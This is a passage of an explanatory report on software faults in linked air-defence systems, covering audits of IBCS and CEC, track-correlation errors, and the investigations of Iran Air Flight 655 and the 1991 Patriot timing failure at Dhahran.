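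GAO also favours digital twins, virtual copies of a product that engineers update with data from the real one. Most of the Army efforts used static models and tested them with data chosen in advance. GAO recommended that the IBCS programme assess whether a twin covering both hardware and software would be practical and affordable. In June 2026 the Army submitted an assessment concluding that its existing modelling and simulation were sufficient. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented, which means that the Army completed the assessment, not that it built a twin.

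In fiscal year 2024, DOT&E urged the Army to develop a connected set of simulations for IBCS and collect the data to check them, as it had in the two previous years. The Army's later assessment may reflect progress since then. The Army may also have applied a different standard, because a simulation that helps engineers compare designs can be too inaccurate to replace a live test.

None of these audits measured how often IBCS would misidentify an aircraft. GAO's leading practices come from companies that want to deliver good products quickly, and a programme could follow all of them and still field an unsafe rule for identifying targets. The audits are most useful for finding where schedule pressure might lead the Army to accept software before it has enough evidence.

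### Golden Dome's command software

Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for the United States, would depend on software that connects an even wider range of equipment. President Donald Trump announced it early in his second term, and the White House has estimated its cost at $175 billion over three years. An official told DefenseScoop in 2026 that the programme's first large tests concentrated on command-and-control software.

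In January 2026, members of Congress's appropriations committees reported that they lacked the budget information to oversee the Golden Dome programme effectively for that fiscal year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget*. Their report does not show whether the command software is in good or bad condition.

GAO (2026) reviewed the Space Development Agency's plan for at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit to detect and track missiles. The agency had underestimated the work in a contract for the ground system and later added software development and integration tasks that it had not fully defined at the start, according to *GAO flags risks in Space Development Agency’s missile-tracking satellite program*. Golden Dome's planners expect to rely on these satellites, so the same problem could delay Golden Dome. But the audit concerns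 the satellites and their ground equipment, so it is only indirect evidence about the command software.

GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) raised a similar concern about SDI, warning that its parts were more likely to be incompatible until the programme settled its overall design. Golden Dome's developers have far better computers and tools, but they still need to agree on what each part will send to the others and when.

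### Inherited code and shared code

Developers can avoid some new work by reusing existing software, which works well when the old and new tasks are similar. NASA's engineers, for example, started from an earlier spacecraft's program when they wrote software to calculate which way a new spacecraft was pointing. They kept many parts and revised others for the new sensors. Such programs had 50,000 to 125,000 lines and took about 18 months, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

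Much of Patriot's automatic-mode software came from Safeguard, which was designed for a different task, according to the Army engineering psychologist John Hawley. Safeguard's designers could assume that almost every object on the radar was hostile and that missing one might kill millions of people. Patriot works lower in the atmosphere, among friendly aircraft, where a mistaken shot is a much greater risk. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* reports that the software was still biased towards firing, and that neither Army leaders nor crews understood this.

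It is unclear from this account whether Patriot's developers copied code or only rules and methods. Safeguard's programmers wrote mostly in CENTRAN, the project's standard language, for a specially designed computer with up to ten processors. Patriot's computer was much smaller, so direct copying would probably have been difficult. The risk is similar either way, because a reused rule can depend on an old assumption even if programmers rewrite every line of code.

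Common code libraries are a more controlled form of reuse. Engineers keep one master copy of the functions that several versions need and build each version from it. If five baselines share a faulty function, the engineers correct it once and test the result in all five. With separate copies, they would have to correct it five times and might miss one. The disadvantage is that a new fault in the library can reach all five baselines at once.

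Modular interfaces can also reduce the work. If ten programs connect through one common interface, engineers maintain ten connections instead of as many as 45. IBCS takes this approach, using hardware kits to connect adapted Patriot and Sentinel equipment to its network. A new radar then needs a connection to the network instead of to every launcher.

Most of the programmes in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reported using or planning modular designs with open interfaces. GAO gathered much of its information through a questionnaire to programme offices, so these reports are better evidence of intentions than of results. A stronger test would compare how many versions each programme maintained before and after adopting a modular design, and how often a correction to one part forced changes in another.

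## How linked air-defence systems come to depend on one another

A common interface makes it easier to connect a radar to a distant launcher, but also lets the radar's errors reach the launcher. Linked units can exchange finished tracks, merge their raw radar measurements, or fire at targets that only another unit can see. As units cooperate more closely, the receiving crew can check less of what it receives with its own equipment.

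### Exchanging finished tracks

A track sent over Link 16 includes a track number, a position, a speed and heading, and an identity. The receiving unit can put the track in the right place on its own map only if it knows when the sender measured the position and where the sender was at the time.

If the sender's clock is wrong by half a second, the track of an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second will appear 125 metres from the correct place. If the sender's estimate of its own position is off by 500 metres, all its tracks will be off by the same distance in the same direction. If its radar is misaligned, so that all its bearings are slightly off, the error grows with distance. A misalignment of 0.1 degrees moves a track by 17 metres at a range of 10 kilometres and by 175 metres at 100 kilometres.

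The receiving crew also depends on the sender's identity label. "Hostile" could mean the sender's crew watched the aircraft attack someone, or only that it did not answer an IFF challenge. Crews use track numbers to make sure they are discussing the same object. If a number is reassigned to a different aircraft, as happened in 1988 before the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, a crew asking about one aircraft can get information about another.

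The receiving unit still has its own radar picture, so its crew can compare the two if its radar can see the aircraft.

### Merging raw measurements

CEC shares the measurements themselves. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an account by the system's developers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, describes how each ship sends the range, bearing and elevation that its radars measure, along with any IFF replies. A processor on every ship combines these data into shared tracks, giving more weight to the more accurate sensors. There is no central computer. Each ship does the same calculation with the same data, so they should all get the same picture.

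Merging measurements from several radars makes tracks more accurate if the radars' errors are independent. Two radars with typical errors of 50 metres give a combined position with an error of about 35 metres, and four give 25 metres. If one ship's radar loses an aircraft behind a cliff, the other ships' measurements also keep its track up to date.

All this requires precise timing and alignment. Each set of CEC equipment contains a caesium atomic clock, and the network keeps the clocks within microseconds of one another. A process called gridlock aligns the radars using local and remote measurements. Gridlock has to compare measurements of the same object, but matching objects is easier once the radars are aligned, so it is safest to start with isolated aircraft.

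CEC also gives each object the same track number on every ship. An operator on the ship that serves as the network control unit can enter identification rules for the whole network. The rules can use an aircraft's speed, its position relative to borders and airways, and its IFF replies.

The developers found that a false-track rate that one ship could tolerate was often too high for a network, so they added processing to remove false tracks. If ten ships each produce two false tracks an hour and share them all, every crew has to deal with 20 an hour. False tracks contributed to one of Patriot's friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003.

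### Firing on another unit's data

With CEC, a ship can also launch a missile and guide it with another ship's radar data, even if its own radar never detects the target. The cruiser USS *Anzio* did this for the first time in June 1994, near Puerto Rico, using data from the cruiser USS *Cape St. George*. When *Anzio* ordered the engagement, *Cape St. George*'s radar automatically began to update the track more often.

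The first target, a drone at high altitude, was fairly easy. The developers reported that in almost all of the harder trials, the missiles came close enough to destroy their targets.

Ships have to be in the right places to engage targets together. *Tactical Decision Aid for CEC Engage on Remote* (Duhon, 2002) describes a planning tool that shows commanders where up to eight Aegis cruisers could jointly engage low-flying cruise missiles. A ship that leaves its planned position may therefore reduce what another ship can shoot at.

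The developers described firing on remote data as "essentially transparent" to operators, meaning that the crew does nothing differently. This saves time in an attack but gives the crew little reason to notice that the evidence for a shot comes from another ship. They have to check the CEC display to see which sensors are contributing to a track.

IBCS similarly separates the radar from the launcher on land. In the platoon that DOT&E assessed in 2024, the Sentinel radar sends its tracks to the operations centre over a fire-control network, and the launcher gets its position and time from a built-in GPS receiver. An error in the position of either the radar or the launcher can spoil the calculation that connects them. The launcher has no radar of its own, and it often had communications faults with the operations centre during simulated missions.

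The table summarises what a receiving unit has to take on trust.

| | Finished tracks over Link 16 | Merged measurements in CEC | Firing on another unit's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | The sender's time for each track | The time of every measurement | The same, with updates fast enough to guide a missile |
| Position | The sender's own position | The positions of all contributing units | The position of the radar relative to the launcher |
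| Alignment | The sender's bearings | The gridlock correction | The gridlock correction, perhaps with no local track to check it against |
| Identity label | The sender's judgement | The network's rules and IFF data | The shared label as grounds for a shot |
| Track number | Both units mean the same object | The automatic numbering is correct | The firing order and the radar data refer to the same object |
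| Software version | Both units interpret messages in the same way | All units merge data in compatible ways | The weapon software also handles remote data correctly |

### How one aircraft becomes two tracks

A small alignment error can upset correlation. If two radars report the sideways position of the same aircraft, each with a typical random error (standard deviation) of 50 metres, the difference between their reports has a standard deviation of √(50² + 50²), or about 71 metres.

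To decide whether the reports describe one aircraft, the software divides the difference by 71 metres and squares the result:

d² = (x₁ − x₂)² / (50² + 50²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two reported positions. If the errors follow a normal distribution and both reports describe the same aircraft, d² is below 3.84 in 95 per cent of cases. Software that uses this limit, called a gate, merges reports less than about 139 metres apart and keeps the others separate.

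If one radar is misaligned by 0.1 degrees and the aircraft is 100 kilometres away, the radar's report shifts by about 175 metres. Even without random error, d² is then 175²/5,000, or about 6.1. That is above the gate, so one aircraft appears as two tracks. Random errors will sometimes bring the reports close enough to merge, but about seven comparisons in ten will still fail, so the extra track may appear and disappear.

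At 50 kilometres, the same misalignment shifts the report by only 87 metres, and d² falls to about 1.5. The crew may then see one symbol for an aircraft when it is nearby and two when it is farther away. More accurate radars make the problem worse unless engineers also improve the alignment. If each radar's random error were 20 metres instead of 50, d² at 100 kilometres would be about 38.

A duplicate track can waste a missile, or endanger a friendly aircraft if only one of the aircraft's two tracks has the "friend" label and the other looks like an unidentified aircraft nearby.

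### How two aircraft become one track

Misalignment can also cause the opposite error. Suppose a friendly fighter and an unidentified aircraft are flying 200 metres apart at the same height and speed. One radar detects only the fighter, and the other only the unidentified aircraft. With aligned radars and no random errors, d² is 200²/5,000, or 8, so the software treats them as two aircraft.

If misalignment moves the second report 175 metres towards the fighter, the two reports are 25 metres apart. d² falls to about 0.1, and the software merges the reports into one track. If the fighter has answered an IFF challenge, the unidentified aircraft may inherit its "friend" label. If the second unit had labelled its aircraft hostile, the fighter could inherit that label instead. The software's rules for resolving conflicts determine which label the merged track keeps.

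Real programs usually compare height, speed and heading as well, often over several updates, so they can avoid many of these mistakes. The extra comparisons help least when aircraft fly close together on similar paths, for example in formation or when an attacker follows an airliner.

Widening the gate produces fewer duplicate tracks but merges more separate aircraft, and narrowing it does the reverse, so engineers cannot remove both errors by adjusting the gate. Better alignment reduces both.

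### How a wrong identity spreads

GAO's *Joint Military Operations* (1998) reports that the Pentagon's Joint Interoperability Test Command recorded 43 significant problems in 15 systems during four joint exercises in 1996 and 1997, when American forces connected many of these systems. A problem was significant if it could cause the loss of life, equipment or supplies. Patriot had eight and Aegis had seven. Most of the 43 came from software faults in individual systems.

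In one case, data labelled a friendly aircraft as hostile and a system did not accept the correction, which led to the simulated shootdown of a commercial airliner. In other cases, duplicate tracks distorted the shared picture, or excess messages overloaded and crashed systems.

The airliner case shows why correcting an aircraft's identity is harder on a network than on a single console. One message can put a wrong label on every unit's display, but every unit then has to accept the correction. If ten units each have an independent 99 per cent chance of accepting it, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one crew will still have the wrong label.

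Repeated labels can also look like confirmation. If three units show an aircraft as hostile because they all received the label from a fourth, they still have only one piece of evidence. A crew that asks another ship to confirm an aircraft's identity therefore also needs to ask what the identification is based on.

The Navy lists consistent identification among CEC's benefits, according to *Cooperative Engagement Capability* (Alexander, 2018). Consistency prevents two ships from treating the same aircraft differently, but if the shared rules are wrong, every ship that applies them can make the same mistake at once.

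The exercise figures are good evidence that these faults occurred in equipment the forces were already using. They do not give an error rate, because they count problems but do not include the number of tracks the systems handled.

### Counting the configurations

Ten types of system can form 45 different pairs, and there are even more combinations to test because each system can run different versions of its software. Five systems with four versions each have 4⁵, or 1,024, possible configurations. Testing one a day would take nearly three years, and some of the software would be out of date before the tests finished.

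Forces use many versions of the same software at once. GAO reported that the Test Command knew of five versions of Aegis software in the fleet but had tested and certified only the oldest and most basic. Aegis officials said the newer versions either had not finished testing with other Navy systems or did not yet work well enough with them. The Air Defense System Integrator, which translates and forwards messages between data links, had about 30 versions in use, none of which had gone through joint testing. The versions of these two systems alone could be combined in 150 ways.

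Interface standards can greatly reduce the number of tests. If each of the five systems has four versions and engineers test the systems in pairs, there are ten pairs with 16 combinations of versions each, or 160 tests. If every version has to meet one common standard instead, engineers can test each of the 20 versions against that standard.

This works only if the standard covers everything that matters. A receiving program can still mishandle a correctly formatted message, for example by ignoring a change of identity. GAO cited a 1996 Pentagon task force's warning that common software standards would not ensure that systems worked together, partly because the systems would still have to translate data and deal with duplicates. Test Command officials said the Integrator did not even conform to the required standards.

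Some effects also depend on more than two systems. Two units may exchange tracks correctly until a third joins and sends the same tracks back under new numbers. Testing systems in pairs, or testing each version against a standard, would probably miss this. Commanders can reduce the problem by testing only the configurations they plan to use, which the US Navy began to do after trouble with two cruisers in 1998.

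### USS *Hue City* and USS *Vicksburg*

CEC had done well in its early trials. In 1994 the developers connected five ships with four types of combat system, and in 1995 they expected the fleet to have a fully certified system the following year. The Navy declared an initial operational capability in late fiscal year 1996, in line with guidance from Congress.

Two years later, software problems kept the cruisers *Hue City* and *Vicksburg* from deploying with a battle group. Richard Price, a naval analyst at GAO, described the problem in Route Fifty's *Bringing high tech to the seas proves a tough challenge* (1998). The Navy had spent $10 million upgrading the ships' computers, but the computers did not work together properly and had only a limited ability to launch weapons. The article calls these the first ships to install CEC, although others had carried a test version in 1994.

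Price blamed the difficulty of connecting old and new systems from different suppliers, each with its own software and databases. "There's no such thing as plug and play," he said. He described the general cause but did not identify a particular fault in the code.

According to GAO's *1999 DOD Budget* (1998), in March 1998 the Navy approved limited production of four Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) systems that year instead of the planned seven, reportedly because of poor interoperability in operational testing and doubts about the software's maturity. Navy testers had concluded that the first software baseline did not perform well enough for use in an operational environment. GAO advised Congress to deny the programme's entire $47.3 million procurement request for 1999.

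The Navy postponed CEC's operational evaluation from fiscal year 1998 to 2000 so the developers could find and fix the problems. It took place in the spring of 2001, according to DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* for fiscal year 2003.

In 1998 the Navy changed how it tested ships that would sail together. In May the Chief of Naval Operations called for more thorough testing before delivery, and in August he ordered every battle group to obtain a certificate of interoperability before deploying (U.S. Naval Institute, 2001).

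To make this practical, the Navy linked its shore laboratories in a network called the Distributed Engineering Plant. The aim was to "move at-sea testing ashore" (U.S. Naval Institute, 1999) and to evaluate combat-system hardware and software early in development. By 2001 the Navy was starting another round of tests to find the root causes of the most persistent problems.

The repair only partly succeeded. DOT&E judged the shipboard version of CEC effective and suitable after the 2001 evaluation, and the Pentagon approved full production in April 2002. But some of the remaining faults required changes to the ships' other combat systems, which the CEC programme manager could not make alone. In 2003, DOT&E saw no evidence that the Navy would soon demonstrate fixes for most of them. DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* for fiscal year 2004 reported that interoperability problems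 still kept operators from getting the full benefit of CEC.

The Navy found the problem before the cruisers had to fight, and nobody was hurt, so the case is stronger evidence about the difficulty of integration than about accidents. It also shows that a successful trial with one set of ships and software may be a poor guide to how the next set will perform. The certification order addressed this by requiring tests of the battle group as a whole rather than of individual ships.

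DOT&E considered the Distributed Engineering Plant, a network on shore, useful for developing software and certifying that systems could work together, but not a substitute for realistic tests at sea with enough ships and aircraft to represent a battle force.

### Wider coverage and shared errors

The advantage of a network is clearest against a cruise missile that flies just above the sea. A ship's radar cannot detect the missile until it comes over the horizon. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the horizon is about 28 kilometres away, allowing for the normal bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. A missile flying at 250 metres per second would cover that distance in less than two minutes.

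A radar in an aircraft at 7,500 metres has a horizon more than 350 kilometres away. Reflections from the sea and the radar's limited power may reduce its useful range, but a ship linked to the aircraft could still gain many minutes of warning. *Mountain Top* (1997), an account of tests against cruise missiles beyond the horizon, describes how aircraft connected through the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) could find and track a missile while ships or units on land supplied the interceptor.

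Networks can also help against ballistic missiles. In a 1994 exercise described by CEC's developers, *Anzio* detected a test missile just after launch. Using *Anzio*'s data, the other ships' radars found it within seconds, and the ships kept a single shared track of it until it fell into the sea.

A network is also less vulnerable to the loss of a radar. If three radars can each cover an area and each is out of action 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three will be out only 0.1 per cent of the time. But a software fault that disables the shared picture 1 per cent of the time would raise the total outage time to about 1.1 per cent, 11 times as much. A backup that did not use the faulty software would reduce this far more than a fourth radar would.

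Errors that leave the network running can be harder to notice. If the aircraft is 70 kilometres from the two misaligned radars, their reports are about 122 metres apart and still pass the gate, so the software merges them. The misalignment alone puts the combined position off by about 61 metres, but the software calculates a typical error of only 35 metres, so merging the data makes the track look more accurate than it is.

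Adding sensors improves position estimates more than it improves identification. Five radars can locate an aircraft precisely without showing whose it is. A network improves identification when one unit has a different kind of evidence, such as an IFF reply or a record of where the aircraft took off. The network's benefits are therefore clearer against a sea-skimming missile than in airspace full of friendly and civilian aircraft.

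Public tests support the claim that ships can use one another's data, but they are weaker evidence of performance in battle. In June 2014 the Navy successfully fired a newer system for networked engagements three times. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization* for fiscal year 2014 notes that the conditions were not realistic and the targets did not represent modern threats.

Testing a network also requires several working units at once. During a December 2023 test of CEC on a *Zumwalt*-class destroyer, equipment failed on a supporting unit, so testers could not evaluate how well CEC distributed data, according to DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* for fiscal year 2024. DOT&E reported that tracking exercises by the cruiser USS *Chosin* in March 2025, some of them with the destroyer USS *Mustin* on a CEC network, revealed performance problems in both Aegis and CEC. Its public account does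 not describe these problems, so they may differ from the 1998 problems.

Crews can limit their dependence on the network by practising without it and by keeping their own radar and IFF data separate enough to compare with the shared picture. This takes training time, and a ship that disconnects loses the wider view that makes the network useful. Crews may also have to work without the network suddenly, as when links dropped out before the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter in 2024.

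## Investigations of Iran Air Flight 655 and the Dhahran missile strike

Some faults, unlike those aboard *Hue City* and *Vicksburg*, first appear in combat, and the best evidence about them is usually an accident investigation. Investigators can combine recordings, program code and testimony to work out how one event led to another, but they cannot show how often the same events occur without an accident, because nobody investigates those cases.

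In the month before the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, American ships in the Persian Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and only two of those challenges were to commercial flights. These figures come from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). They exclude airliners that a crew briefly mistook for fighters and then identified correctly, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. Some mistakes also end without a shot, as on 8 June 1988, when a British Airways flight followed the frigate USS *Halyburton*'s instruction to turn and had a near miss with another airliner.

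### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988, *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later, *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The captain, Will Rogers, learned that the aircraft might be a threat about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, reconstructed the flight mainly from tapes recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system. The table gives distances from the ship in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each) and heights in feet (1,000 feet is about 300 metres).

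| Time (GMT) | Distance | Recorded height | Events aboard *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | – | The radar detects the airliner. An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy". |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable at about this time. |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 fighter. |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight, and Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge him. |
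| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 | The aircraft does not answer radio warnings. Rogers holds his fire. |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Shortly after this, an operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending. |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship. |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits the airliner. |

Rogers believed he was firing at an F-14 descending towards his ship. The tapes show that the aircraft was climbing and never sent the military code.

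### A reply from the wrong aircraft

The F-14 identification came from a single IFF reply. Intelligence reports had linked one military code, Mode II-1100, with Iranian F-14s. Throughout its flight, the airliner used only Mode III, which civil and military aircraft share.

The identification supervisor read the military code on a separate IFF panel, which accepted replies only from a chosen area. When he selected the airliner on his screen just after take-off, the panel set that area over Bandar Abbas. The area stayed there until an operator moved it by hand, and the supervisor did not move it for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

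The Aegis software never attached the military code to the airliner's track. The supervisor had in effect linked the two himself by assuming that the reply came from the aircraft he had selected. He announced the result over an internal voice circuit, and a colleague tagged the track "F-14" on the ship's large screens. Anyone who then looked at the screens saw the label but not the single doubtful reply it was based on.

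### A recorded climb and a reported descent

The error over height is harder to explain. The ship's radar and the height reports from the airliner's transponder both showed a steady climb. Crew members on the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, also remembered it climbing. Yet several people aboard *Vincennes* remembered a descent, and the Pentagon's first public account repeated their version. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially described an aircraft diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

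Several operators recalled a height of about 7,800 feet around the time of firing, when the airliner was at nearly 13,000. Fogarty traced one supervisor's figure to the falling aircraft, which passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missiles hit. A figure from after the impact cannot explain the reports of a descent that Rogers received before he fired.

The reports that the aircraft was descending came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, whose console showed its altitude increasing. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had confused altitude with distance, or had called out only the distance and his listeners had taken it for altitude. Either mistake would have been easy to make, because the airliner was about 12 miles away when it was at about 12,000 feet.

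### The disputed change of track number

Rogers argued for another explanation, that a change in the airliner's track number and a second aircraft had confused the crew. *Vincennes* first reported the airliner over Link 11, an older naval data link, as track 4474, and the number then changed to 4131. Dotterway (1992) compared the recorded data with the witnesses' recollections and interviewed Rogers for *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, and supported his argument.

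Jeffrey Ding summarises her reconstruction in *Machine Failing*. Aegis automatically replaced 4474 with 4131, the number that *Sides* had entered for the same aircraft. It then assigned 4474 to an American naval aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone aboard *Vincennes* who asked for an update on 4474 would have received the height of the naval aircraft, which was descending.

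The US Department of Defense timeline supports part of this. At 06:52 an operator aboard *Vincennes* called up track 4474 for five seconds and saw data for an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet. Another operator later remembered the airliner reaching 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away, but its recorded height at that distance was 8,400 feet. If the second operator had mistaken the other aircraft's height for the airliner's, the airliner's true height moments later would have looked like a descent.

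Other evidence counts against the reconstruction. The ship's system dropped track 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator called it up, but the coordinator was still reporting a descent when the airliner was 11 miles away and again at nine miles. Rogers also had an obvious interest in an explanation that blamed his crew less.

Fogarty ruled out a mix-up over Link 11 because no second aircraft had carried the track number 4131. However, the number that passed to another aircraft was 4474, so the question remains open. Investigators could not resolve it from the tapes because they could not recover what Rogers and two of his senior officers had called up on their consoles. There is good evidence that 4474 was reused, but much less evidence that the reuse affected the decision to fire.

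### What the displays left out

Whatever caused the error, the displays made it hard to catch. Aegis showed an aircraft's current altitude as a number on a small read-out at each console. It had no indicator of whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, and it could not show altitude in real time on the four large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched.

Between 29 and 10 miles from the ship, the airliner climbed almost 6,000 feet in about three minutes, or roughly 160 feet every five seconds. To notice this, an operator had to read a five-digit number, remember it while dealing with other aircraft, read it again and compare the two readings. An arrow beside the number would have shown the climb at a glance.

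Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at RCA, the main contractor for Aegis, told Ding that he had argued for such an indicator in the mid-1970s. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system. He also recalled that the Navy reviewed the written software requirements in one meeting of a few hours. His account may be one-sided, since he was describing an old argument that he had lost. But after the shootdown, Crowe recommended examining nearly the same change, a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

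### Stress or design

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised him suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the coordinator, convinced he was watching an F-14 attack, unconsciously fitted new information to that belief.

The conditions were stressful. As the airliner approached, the ship turned sharply at 30 knots to keep its working gun pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. But the medical team arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and it is difficult to establish from testimony what someone unconsciously ignored.

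Ding argues that the investigators paid too little attention to design. By his count, their report refers to Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. He cites later studies that blame too much information and awkward displays instead of a shared bias.

The stress and display explanations are compatible. A person under stress finds it harder to remember and compare numbers, so a poor display does the most harm in the conditions Fogarty described. The official recommendations covered both. Fogarty asked the Navy to study stress, to consider showing altitude on the large screens, and to find a way to make the IFF panel's window follow the selected track. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said that the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Researchers later tested new displays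 experimentally.

A better display might not have saved the airliner. Crowe thought knowing the correct height would probably not have changed the decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. But General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Rogers had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile limit without firing, although his officers had told him it was an F-14. He was apparently still waiting for better evidence, which makes Crist's view somewhat more convincing.

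### A timing error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, it killed 28 Americans and wounded 97 people, and no Patriot missile was fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to an error in how Patriot's computer handled time.

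After the radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be when the radar next looked. It then searched only the range gate, a small window around that point. An echo inside the gate confirmed that the object was a Scud, and the computer ignored everything outside the gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection, so an error in the time moved the gate away from the missile.

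The computer counted the time since it had started in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction (0.000110011001100…), just as one third is in decimal, so the computer's 24-bit registers could hold only its first digits.

The computer scientist Robert Skeel worked out the size of the error. According to Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), the computer kept 23 digits after the point, which gives 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) instead of 0.1. Each tenth of a second was therefore too short by 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.000000095 seconds. In 100 hours the computer counted 3.6 million tenths, so the total error was:

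3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.343 seconds

The table shows how the error grew, using GAO's times and distances. The last column is based on Israeli data, which showed that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. If that shift was 55 metres, the gate was about 275 metres long.

| Hours of running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
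| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

At a shift of 50 per cent, the missile is at the edge of the gate, and the system can no longer track it. The distances assume a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO gives a speed of 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 metres per second) elsewhere in its report. At that speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. The missile would have been far outside the gate at either speed.

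GAO had no recording of the failure because Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders had decided against portable ones for fear that they might shut the system down. GAO's staff instead examined the computer's design and program instructions, and checked the Army's correction by repeating the key calculations. Their work is strong evidence that the fault existed and was large enough to stop the battery from tracking the Scud. It does not show that a correct clock would have saved the barracks, since, as Skeel notes, there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

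### Why a partial correction mattered

Skeel noticed that the shortened value of 0.1 could not explain the failure by itself. The prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, and the same small error affects both times. If the true times are t₁ and t₂, and ε is the relative error of 2⁻²⁰, the computer calculates:

t₂(1 − ε) − t₁(1 − ε) = (t₂ − t₁)(1 − ε)

For pulses one second apart, the calculated interval is wrong by about a millionth of a second, however long the computer has been running. A Scud travels less than two millimetres in a millionth of a second.

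Skeel made further inquiries and found that programmers had changed the software for the Gulf War. To help Patriot deal with fast ballistic missiles, they had added a more accurate routine for converting time. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer could therefore subtract an inaccurate time from an accurate one:

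t₂ − t₁(1 − ε) = (t₂ − t₁) + εt₁

The extra term, εt₁, grows with the running time and reaches 0.34 seconds after 100 hours. The two errors had almost completely cancelled each other until the programmers corrected only one.

Skeel does not name his source for the missing corrections, and GAO's report does not mention them. But his account explains why the total running time mattered, which the shortened value of 0.1 alone does not. It also shows why such a fault is easy to miss. The new routine was correct and would have passed a test on its own, but the fault lay in older code that the programmers had left unchanged.

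### Why the fix arrived late

The Army was warned two weeks before the Dhahran strike. Israeli commanders had used data recorders and found that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours, and the Patriot project office received this finding on 11 February. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach the 50 per cent limit after 8 × 50/20, or 20 hours.

GAO found that Army officials had not used the Israeli data to work out this limit. The designers had expected Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. The officials thought the Israeli crews were unusual and assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets.

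Army officials released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long that was. By 25 February the battery protecting Dhahran Air Base had run for more than 100 hours, so it was last restarted on or before the day of the warning. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, one day after the strike. Officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

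The crew could have kept the error small without new software by restarting the system every few hours. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. But a crew that expected a Scud at any moment had good reason to leave the system on, and the warning did not specify a number of hours that they could weigh against the risk of a restart.

### Wrong calculations and poor displays

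The software at Dhahran miscalculated, and the crew had no practical way to notice. Aboard *Vincennes*, the software had the correct altitude, but the displays made it hard for a busy crew to see that the aircraft was climbing.

Engineers need different tests to find these two kinds of fault. They could have found the Patriot error by running the system for a day and comparing its predicted positions with the correct ones, and the Army did run an endurance test after the war. Aegis would have passed such a test because its figures were accurate. To find its weakness, testers would have had to measure what operators understood from the display while they handled several tasks under pressure.

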